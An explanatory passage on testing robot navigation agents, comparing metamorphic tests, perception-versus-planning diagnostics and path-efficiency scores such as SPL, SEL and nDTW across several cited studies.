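A tester can prevent a camera change from adding information by computing each follow-up image from the one the original camera would have produced at the same spot. For example, to narrow the view, the tester could keep the central two thirds of the image at its original size and black out the rest. A chair in that central part would cover as many pixels as before, so the agent would not see it in finer detail.

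Enlarging the cropped picture to fill the frame would make the chair bigger without adding detail, so comparing the enlarged crop with a real narrow camera would help to explain the chair example. If the enlarged crop shortened routes as much as the narrow camera did, the network would seem to need objects to appear large. If only the narrow camera helped, the extra detail would be the likelier reason.

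For lighting, the tester could darken the finished image instead of dimming the lamps. In the example above, the bed and the wall would both go from 255 to about 128, and the edge between them would still be missing. The tests by Jiang and colleagues damage images in roughly this way, by blurring, darkening or covering pictures the simulator has already produced. There is no equally simple way to change materials, because painting a new surface onto an object can make its outline clearer.

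These precautions would probably reduce the number of violations, but they make the remaining ones easier to interpret. If an agent takes shorter routes on average when its images contain strictly less information, it is failing to use something in the original images. It still isn't clear whether the agent fails to recognise the target or recognises it and chooses badly. A network may also do better with a darkened image because that image is more like the ones it was trained on.

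### Giving the agent true detections

One way to separate bad planning from bad perception is to remove recognition errors and see whether the detours remain. The experiments by Wu and colleagues include a partial version of this test. SigLIP-Det has a correct box around the target, so it doesn't need to recognise it, yet it had the highest average violation rate of the four models.

If missed targets were the main cause of violations, the true boxes should have lowered the violation rate, especially when the tester changed only the materials and lighting. In that test, the rate was 36.3 percent for SigLIP-Det and 40.6 percent for the ordinary SigLIP model. The difference of 4.3 points has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

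This is weak evidence that poor recognition of the target isn't the only cause of violations. SigLIP-Det completed many more searches than SigLIP, probably including harder ones with more room for detours. The box also marks only the target, so the model still has to recognise doors, corridors and the kind of room it is in. The number of steps saved in the same houses, with and without the box, would be a better measure, because violation rates depend so much on chance.

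Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *StopWatch*, ran a better-controlled experiment on success rates. They trained an agent to search for objects by having it imitate a program that explores unfamiliar buildings. When the goal was a kind of object it had not been trained to find, the agent came within 0.25 metres of it in 76 percent of episodes but succeeded in only 52 percent. Before every action, they then gave the same policy a correct text description of which objects were in view and how far away the goal was, and its success rate rose to 89 percent. In every remaining failure, the agent reached the step limit.

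They next built a system with separate models for perception and action, so they could correct one kind of error at a time. It succeeded in 69.6 percent of episodes with its own perception. Correcting the distance to goals it had already recognised raised this to 78.6 percent, and correcting the list of visible objects as well raised it to 91.6 percent. The exploring program that supplied the training routes succeeded in about 96 percent. Perception errors therefore accounted for most of the gap between the system and that program.

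Better perception models close part of this gap without any change to the policy. With true distances supplied, the policy succeeded in 78.6 percent of episodes using Liu and colleagues' own perception model and 81.4 percent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra reported the goal in 95.9 percent of the images that contained it, but it took at least nine times as long per step, so it isn't yet a practical replacement.

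One of their examples resembles the bed search. The agent LightNav-0 had a flower vase in view within 0.25 metres at step 40, but turned away and stopped 7.4 metres from it at step 280. The run counted as a failure. If the agent had returned to the vase at step 280, the run would have counted as a success with 240 wasted steps, and the path alone would not have shown that the cause was a missed vase.

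Liu and colleagues measured how perception affects success, and its effect on route length could be smaller. A tester could use their design to measure that effect by running the same policy in the same houses, once with its own perception and once with correct descriptions, and comparing the step counts wherever both runs succeed.

### Changing the action or the images, but not both

Replacing an action doesn't change the lighting or the camera, so it can't make the target easier to see from any spot. However, this test's lower violation rate doesn't show how much recognition matters, because the two runs also share their first half. For a fair comparison, the tester would change the lighting only from the midpoint on.

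Replacing an action also doesn't rule out recognition as a cause. A robot that turns right instead of left gets different images from then on, and one of them may happen to show the target clearly.

A more direct test would move the robot along a fixed route and change only what the model sees. For the bed, the tester could replay the actions of the 44-step route in the original bright light and give the model the images, ignoring its choices but recording the probability it gives to each action. Suppose that at the end of the route, the model gives the stop action a probability of 90 percent in dim light and 2 percent in bright light. Then it is failing to recognise the bed in bright light, or at least failing to respond to it. If the probability is 90 percent in both, the model can recognise the bed from there in bright light, and the extra 105 steps are due to something earlier in the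 search.

The long route is worth testing in the same way. The tester would replay the actions of the 149-step run until the robot reaches the bedroom door, switch to the dimmer light, and let the model take over. If the robot then goes straight to the bed, but doesn't when the test is repeated from the same point with the original light, the lighting at that moment accounts for the detour. Both tests need only a simulator and the recorded actions. Wu and colleagues don't report running either.

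### Asking the agent what it sees

The SPOC models produce only actions, so a tester can't question them. Many newer agents use large models that also answer in words. *Dive into the Scene* (2026) compares what two such models reported in a navigation environment with the simulator's list of objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, missed the target of the task in 41.7 percent of samples, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash missed it in 22.6 percent. Reports of objects that weren't there were much rarer, at 2.3 and 4.6 percent. Missing a target in view could send an agent on a long detour. Both models date from 2025, and the results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the best current models miss far fewer targets.

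Recognising an object isn't enough, because the agent also has to work out where it is. Xu and colleagues designed *MetaSpace* to test this ability separately. To reduce the effect of recognition errors, they marked objects in the images with boxes from a detection program before asking the agents about them. Six metamorphic relations determine whether the answers are consistent:

| Relation | What the answers must satisfy |
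|---|---|
| Transitivity | If B is east of A and C is north of B, then C is north-east of A |
| Symmetry | If B is east of A, then A is west of B, and the distance is the same both ways |
| Contradiction | B cannot be both east and west of A, or both 2 and 3 steps away |
| Triangle inequality | The distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C |
| Size and depth | An object that looks twice as tall in one image must be half as far away |
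| Size ratio | If a table is twice as tall as a stool in one image, it must be so in another |

The questions about direction and distance cover the agent's own movements as well as the positions of objects. A program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, stores each answer as a fact and looks for conflicts. The last two relations allow some error because size estimates are inexact. For size and depth, the ratio of apparent sizes and the ratio of distances must differ by less than 0.1. If a lamp looks twice as tall in one image as in another, distances of 3 and 6 metres are consistent, but 3 and 5 are not.

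Xu and colleagues took images from 60 runs by household robots, 48 by robot arms and 50 by drones. This gave 30,300 test cases, which they put to six agents built on models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-VL. The tests found 90,422 errors, about half of the 181,800 answers they checked. Each agent's score for an ability is

1 − (number of violations / number of test cases).

Under this formula, the agents averaged between 0.44 and 0.52. The five people averaged 0.96, but they answered only a tenth of the questions. The agents were fairly good at estimating object size, with all but one scoring above 0.7. They were worst at directions, especially when the answer depended on how the scene would look from another viewpoint.

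To check the relations' accuracy, Xu and colleagues examined 1,000 of the reported errors by hand and found nine false alarms, a precision of 99.1 percent. All nine involved the two size relations, whose tolerances are sometimes too strict for difficult images. The researchers set these tolerances using human volunteers' estimates, so people were bound to do well on those two relations. This doesn't affect the comparison for directions, because they have no such tolerance.

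But the transitivity rule depends on what the compass words mean. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, north-east followed by north must give north-east. Suppose B is 1 metre east and 1 metre north of A, and C is 5 metres north of B. Then C is 1 metre east and 6 metres north of A, and an agent that picks the nearest of eight compass points would correctly answer "north". The rule works only if "north-east" covers every direction between north and east. The human scores and the hand check suggest that this seldom caused trouble, but a tester should define the compass words in the question.

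Xu and colleagues also estimated how many errors the method misses. They applied it and several existing benchmarks to the same runs, and five reviewers judged which of the errors found could matter in practice. *MetaSpace* found 988 of these 1,080 errors, so it missed about 8.5 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because the total excludes errors that every method missed. The symmetry test also can't detect an agent that is consistently wrong. If an agent reports that a lamp is left of a sofa and that the sofa is right of the lamp, it passes even if the lamp is really on the right.

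Many of the direction errors seem to come from reasoning rather than perception. Xu and colleagues examined 100 errors in which the agent had to describe a scene from a new viewpoint, and most arose when it converted directions between viewpoints. GPT-4o scored 0.11 on these questions, 0.15 when asked to reason step by step, and 0.45 when asked to draw up a map on an 11-by-11 grid first. The images were the same each time, so they must have contained information that the model hadn't been using. In *VLN-MME*, Zhao, Zhou and Wu (2026) tested large models as navigators and found that adding step-by-step reasoning together with self-reflection made performance worse, which they attribute to weak reasoning about three-dimensional space.

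A navigation agent could recognise a bed and know that it should go there, yet turn the wrong way. A test that only distinguishes perception errors from planning errors would have to count this as one or the other. *MetaSpace* can reveal that an agent is prone to this error, but a wrong answer to a question doesn't prove that the agent made the same mistake while moving.

### Correcting one error at a time

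In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chen and colleagues trace failed runs by checking each of the agent's abilities separately, which they can do only if the agent reports intermediate results. They compare its plan with a near-optimal route and its action with the next step of its own plan. They also use an image-labelling program to list the objects it should have seen, and a record of the run to show what it should have remembered.

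An error doesn't necessarily cause a failure, so the method also tests what happens when the error is corrected. It returns to the moment of the error, replaces the agent's output with the expected one, and continues the run. If the run now succeeds, the error counts as a cause. If several errors pass this test, the method attributes the failure to the earliest. In one example, an agent stood in front of the mirror it had to find, didn't recognise it and walked away. In another, an agent planned too long a route and ran out of steps.

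The table gives the average number of failures that the method traced to each ability.

| Agent | Perception | Memory | Planning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApexNav | 72.2 | 66.3 | 52.5 | 59.5 |
| MGDM | 74.7 | 56.1 | 49.3 | 64.7 |
| Mem2Ego | 61.4 | 42.8 | 66.1 | 63.4 |

Perception was the most common cause of failure in two agents and planning in the third. These results don't show how often each kind of failure occurs in normal use, because the program that generated the instructions was designed to test an ability less once it had found many failures there. Randomly generated instructions give a better idea. When the three agents followed those, the method traced 28 percent of their failures to perception, 19 percent to memory, 24 percent to planning and 29 percent to decisions.

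Even these shares depend on the standard used to judge each ability. Chen and colleagues judge plans against a route from a program with access to the map, so a sensible guess about where to look can count as a planning error. Correcting that error gives the agent information it couldn't have had, so it is unsurprising if the agent then reaches its goal. Correcting perception, by contrast, only adds what was already in the image.

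Chen and colleagues tested the method by repairing the failures it had found. Correcting the ability identified as the cause rescued 84 to 86 percent of perception failures, 81 to 84 percent of memory failures, 86 to 90 percent of planning failures and 95 to 97 percent of decision failures. These rates are lower than one would expect. The method attributes a failure to an error only if correcting that error has already rescued the run, so the same correction should work every time. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors in perception, memory and planning are harder to repair because they affect later decisions, but that doesn't explain why a correction would work once and then fail. The cause might be random variation between runs or a difference between the repair and the original correction.

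The method could be adapted to inefficient successes by counting an error as a cause if correcting it shortens the run by at least, say, 20 percent. The SPOC models don't output their perception results, so a tester can't correct them directly. With SigLIP-Det, however, the tester controls the box that marks the target. The tester could hide the box the first time the target comes into view, show it as usual afterward, and measure how many steps one missed detection adds.

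### Are failed searches and slow searches alike?

Several developers have sorted their agents' failures by cause, and most found that perception caused more of them than movement or planning did. *CovNav* (2026) attributes 45 to 52 percent of failed searches to perception and 28 to 35 percent to getting stuck or heading for places the agent couldn't reach. In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025), wrong detections caused 68 failures in 1,000 episodes, and getting trapped caused 17. The most common wrong detection was mistaking a bed for a sofa. In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), the most common cause of failure was detecting the wrong target, which accounted for failures in 115 of 600 episodes.

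In *CSG-Nav* (2026), however, planning problems make up the largest share of the remaining failures, mostly because the agent chose a promising direction but then had difficulty in a narrow or cluttered space, or ran out of steps in a large building. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) tested the same system in two settings and reports that wrong and missed detections made up 60 percent of the causes of failure in real buildings and 43 percent in simulation. Problems with route planning and motor control made up none in real buildings and 29 percent in simulation.

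These figures don't apply directly to violations, because a violation requires a successful source run. An agent that mistakes a sofa for a bed and stops there has failed, so the pair is discarded. An agent that overlooks the bed may come back to it later and succeed after a long detour. Slow successes therefore probably involve fewer false detections and more missed detections than failures do. A false detection can still waste steps if the agent walks to the sofa, corrects the error and continues searching.

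## What do these tests add when the shortest path can be computed?

Metamorphic tests add little if the aim is to find long routes in a simulator. A program with access to the map can compute how many steps a run wasted, whereas a metamorphic test can prove only part of that waste and may miss all of it. The tests can still reveal that a reference path is too long, and they are more useful where no reference path is available.

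### Success weighted by path length

The standard efficiency score for navigation is SPL, or success weighted by path length, which Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018. For N episodes, it is

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ),

where Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, pᵢ is the length of the agent's path, and ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal.

Suppose the shortest path is 10 metres in each of three episodes. The agent reaches the goal in 10 metres in the first episode, takes 20 metres in the second, and fails in the third. The episodes score 1, 0.5 and 0, so the SPL is their average, 0.5. An agent that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary also scores 0.5, as does one that fails half the time and otherwise takes the shortest path. To measure efficiency alone, a tester has to look at individual episodes or divide the SPL by the success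 rate.

Anderson and colleagues considered an SPL of 0.5 a good result in unfamiliar and reasonably complex environments, and suggested calibrating the score by measuring how well people do.

SPL measures distance in metres, whereas the metamorphic tests count steps, and the two can disagree. In *Selective Visual Representations Improve Convergence and Generalization for Embodied AI* (2023), one agent succeeded more often and in fewer steps than another but had a lower SPL. The paper therefore introduces SEL, success weighted by episode length, which replaces the distances in SPL's formula with step counts. Ehsani and colleagues use SEL for the SPOC models, partly because a robot can use many steps to move its arm without travelling.

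### Reference paths in the simulator

To compute either score, a tester needs a map, the target's position and a path-planning program. Simulators usually provide all three. *NavVerse* (2026), a benchmark for robots that move between indoor and outdoor spaces, can output the target's position and a reference path for each episode without showing them to the agent.

The SPOC planner works from a navigation mesh, a map of the floor area where the robot can move. It finds the nearest object of the requested kind, follows the shortest path to it, and turns until the object is near the centre of the camera image. Ehsani and colleagues also use their planners to check that a task is feasible.

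The test set Wu and colleagues used therefore contained a reference path for each task. They could have used these paths to estimate how many steps each source run wasted, but they used them only to sort the cases by length.

A shortest path is a harsh standard for an agent that has to search, so Liu and colleagues leave SPL out of their main results. In an appendix, they report it beside a variant that replaces the shortest path with the path of a program that explores the building until it finds the goal. Their agent scored 36.5 out of 100 on ordinary SPL and 50.7 on the variant. Given correct descriptions of what was in view, the policy succeeded in over 90 percent of episodes, but its SPL was still only 48.8. Much of the shortfall in ordinary SPL therefore came from having to search, roughly as that program does.

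### How much waste does each method find?

Suppose the shortest route to a chair takes 40 steps, and the agent takes 120 steps both in the source run and in a follow-up run with different lighting. The agent passes the metamorphic test because the follow-up run isn't shorter. Comparing the source run with the shortest route shows that the agent took three times as many steps as necessary.

If the follow-up run had taken 100 steps, the test would have reported a violation but proved only that at least 20 steps were unnecessary. The reference path shows that the true number is 80.

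Adding more pairs doesn't solve this problem. An agent that always visits the rooms in the same order, whatever the lighting, could pass the lighting test in 200 houses and still take a poor route in most of them.

When a violation does occur, it puts a limit on the run's efficiency score. If the change didn't shorten the best route, the shortest route takes at most L_mut steps, the length of the follow-up run. The source run's credit is therefore at most

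L_mut / L_orig = 1 − VS,

where VS is the severity measure that Wu and colleagues define. A severe violation, with a saving of more than 20 percent, means that the source run deserves less than 80 percent of full credit. The toilet search deserves at most 113/367, or 31 percent.

The published figures suggest that the tests missed many inefficient runs. Dividing DINOv2's SEL by its success rate shows that its average successful run earned 69 percent of full credit in the evaluation by Ehsani and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues replaced one of its actions, 84.3 percent of the pairs passed. Even if every source run with a violation had deserved no credit at all, the source runs that passed could have averaged at most 0.688 / 0.843, or 82 percent. If the runs with violations deserved half credit, those that passed averaged about 72 percent. This calculation assumes that the agent was about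 as efficient in both studies, which is plausible because they used the same model and benchmark. (Some of the missing credit is again the price of searching.)

### When the reference path is too long

A metamorphic test can sometimes show that a reference path is wrong. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark set in the game Minecraft, computes its reference paths with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. It runs A* on a grid of points half a block apart, with simplified rules for movement and collisions, so the reference lengths are approximate. The measured length of the agent's path is also approximate, because the benchmark records the agent's position only about once a second and may miss some movement in between.

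A coarse grid can make an inefficient route look efficient. If a planner can move only along rows and columns, a diagonal trip of 10 metres becomes a reference path of 14.1 metres. An agent that travels 13 metres then gets full credit, because the formula caps the score at 1. If the same agent takes 11 metres after the tester changes the lighting, the violation proves that both the first route and the reference path were too long.

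References for tasks that involve picking things up are even less likely to be the shortest possible. The SPOC planner raises the arm to the object's height, turns the wrist, extends the arm, turns the wrist again, lowers the arm, closes the gripper and lifts. It also has an option to repeat the attempt with a probability of 20 percent, so that models trained on its examples learn to correct small errors. The resulting plan works, but there may well be a shorter one. An agent could therefore match the planner's step count and still waste steps, which a shorter follow-up run would reveal.

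When a tester already has a reliable reference path, the changed scenarios can help explain why a route is inefficient. Suppose the agent wastes 80 steps in the original lighting and 10 in dimmer light, and repeated runs give similar numbers. The reference path shows that the first route was too long, and the comparison suggests that the lighting contributed.

### Do better models have fewer violations?

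The table compares Ehsani and colleagues' published object search results with the average violation rates that Wu and colleagues found. The efficiency score is SEL, and the next column shows SEL divided by the success rate. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Success rate | Efficiency score | Average credit per success | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 47.5 | 32.7 | 69 | 26.5 |
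| SigLIP | 55.0 | 42.2 | 77 | 31.2 |
| SigLIP-Nav | 57.5 | not reported | not reported | 33.0 |
| SigLIP-Det | 85.0 | 61.4 | 72 | 37.0 |

The models that succeeded more often also had more violations, so treating a low violation rate as a sign of quality would rank the models in the reverse order of their success rates. With only four models, this reversal would occur by chance 1 time in 24, so it isn't strong evidence of a general pattern.

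A model with a lower violation rate isn't necessarily more efficient either. DINOv2 had the fewest violations, but its successful runs earned the least credit on average.

One reason the violation rate can rank agents wrongly is that it depends on how much an agent's two runs differ. Suppose the shortest route takes 50 steps. One agent always takes 100, so it has no violations and gets half credit. A clearly better agent takes 50 steps half the time and 60 the other half, at random. It gets 92 percent of full credit on average, but it has violations in a quarter of pairs, those in which a 50-step run follows a 60-step one.

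The models also completed different sets of tasks. Suppose a weak model succeeds only in 100 houses where the target is easy to find, and has violations in 10 of them. A stronger model does equally well in those houses and also succeeds in 70 harder ones, with violations in 42. Its violation rate is 52/170, or 31 percent, compared with 10 percent for the weak model. But the stronger model does at least as well in every house, because reaching the target by an inefficient route is better than not reaching it.

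The average credit per success has the same problem because it also leaves out failures. A tester could rank the models more fairly by comparing each one's step count with the reference path only in houses where all four succeed. This would require no new runs, but it would exclude the harder houses.

### Where no reference path exists

A real building may have no map, and a floor plan may not show furniture or which doors are open. A map may also lack the information needed to compute some properties of a route, such as the energy it takes to cross a thick carpet or the risk of bumping into someone.

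A metamorphic test doesn't need a map, but the tester has to restore the scene before the follow-up run. The robot must return to the same position and heading, and its model must start without any memory of the source run. Doors, furniture and the target must be where they were, so if the task was to fetch a mug, somebody has to put it back. People and pets can change the best route between runs, so the building should ideally be empty.

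The robot will never return to exactly the same spot, so the tester has to allow for the difference as if the start had been moved on purpose.

Some of the four changes are easier than others to make in a real building. A tester can dim a lamp, crop the camera image, replace an action or give the robot a temporary target, but changing what the furniture is made of is hardly practical.

Real-world tests also produce few usable pairs. Ehsani and colleagues tested object search in a real six-room apartment, with 18 runs covering six targets from three starting positions. The ordinary SPOC model succeeded in half of them. If each follow-up run had an independent 50% chance of success, only four or five pairs would be left to compare. At the average violation rate found in simulation, those pairs would contain one or two violations.

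In their planning tests, Eisenhut and colleagues stop a follow-up run as soon as its cost is too high to reveal a bug. Doing the same here would save time. If a robot's source run took 120 steps, its follow-up run could stop after 120 steps. But the tester then wouldn't learn how much longer the follow-up run would have been, which is needed to compare averages over many houses.

A simpler test is often possible without changing the scenario. A person can steer the robot to the target once by a sensible route, using the same set of actions. If this takes 60 steps and the agent took 120, the agent's route was at least 60 steps longer than necessary. The person may know the building, so this too is a comparison in hindsight.

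In a simulator without a suitable planner, a search program can be used instead. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) presents one that needs no description of how the environment works. It sends sequences of actions to the simulator, observes the resulting states, and looks for a sequence that reaches the goal. The paper uses it to find out whether a task is solvable, but a sequence shorter than the agent's would also prove that the agent's was not the best.

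The number of possible action sequences grows very quickly with their length. A SPOC robot has six actions that move its base, which gives more than 3 quadrillion sequences of 20 steps, although many end in the same place. The search program therefore limits the length of its plans and uses a heuristic to decide which to explore. When the task is long, running the agent a second time may take less computation than the search, because the agent usually has some guidance on where to go.

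### When a shorter route is worse

If the instruction describes a route, taking a shortcut is an error. Suppose an agent is told to walk 4 metres up a hall, 4 metres along a gallery and 4 metres back down to a painting. An open door leads straight from the start to the painting, which is 4 metres away. An agent that obeys the instruction travels 12 metres and gets an SPL of 0.33, while one that uses the door gets 1.

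The path-matching score that *From Instruction Following to Cognitive Navigation* lists for such tasks is normalised dynamic time warping, or nDTW. Dynamic time warping matches the points on the agent's path with the points on the reference path in order, and allows one point to match several. It chooses the matching with the smallest total distance, D. The score is

nDTW = exp[−D / (nd)],

where n is the number of points on the reference path and d is the distance from the goal within which a run counts as a success. For tasks with a described route, d is typically 3 metres, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026).

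The reference path to the painting has 13 points, one at every metre. The obedient agent matches all of them, so the smallest total distance, D, is 0 and its nDTW score is 1. For the agent that uses the door, D is 32 metres and the score is exp(−32/39), or 0.44. SPL and nDTW therefore rank the two agents in opposite orders.

A metamorphic test based on length would have the same flaw as SPL. Suppose the agent follows the instruction in the source run, but misses the turn in the follow-up run, where the light is dimmer, and goes through the door. The follow-up run is 67 percent shorter, so the test reports a severe violation in the source run, although the agent went wrong in the follow-up run. To prevent this, the tester has to count a run as successful only if the agent also follows the described route.

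Even when the agent can choose its own route, the best one depends on what the tester wants to minimise. Suppose a SPOC robot can reach a chair by either of two routes:

| Route | Distance | Moves | Turns | Steps | Energy units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winding | 5.0 m | 25 | 12 | 37 | 137 |
| Straighter | 5.4 m | 27 | 4 | 31 | 139 |

The energy figures assume that a move uses 5 units and a turn uses 1. The winding route is shorter and uses less energy, but the straighter one takes fewer steps. The planner used to train the SPOC models chose the shortest distance, whereas Wu and colleagues counted steps. A model that had learned perfectly from the planner would take the winding route, and a follow-up run along the straighter one would then count as a violation.

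The fastest route may also differ from the shortest one. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the fastest route depends on how the robot moves and which way it faces at the start. A robot that can drive in smooth curves may save time by taking a wider path, but SPL rewards tight turns around obstacles. The paper proposes a score based on completion time instead.

Tight turns can also be less safe. Anderson and colleagues recommend reporting collisions, time and energy alongside SPL, and *NavVerse* records at each step whether the robot is touching an obstacle. A tester could use these measures to report a violation only if the follow-up run is better on at least one and no worse on any other. If the follow-up run saved 30 steps but hit a table twice, the pair would pass. With this rule, the tester doesn't have to decide how many extra steps are as bad as a collision,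 but will miss some bad routes. For example, an agent that wasted 200 steps would pass if its follow-up run used slightly more energy.

The tester could instead combine the measures into one score, where lower is better, for example by counting each collision as 50 extra steps. The metamorphic argument still works if the follow-up run's actions would have the same score in the original scenario. This is true of steps, but not always of energy or risk. Replacing a carpet with tiles leaves the number of steps unchanged but may save energy, so lower energy use in the follow-up run wouldn't show that the source route was wasteful. Similarly, a robot that moves through a dark room may be more likely to trip someone than one that takes the same path with the lights on.
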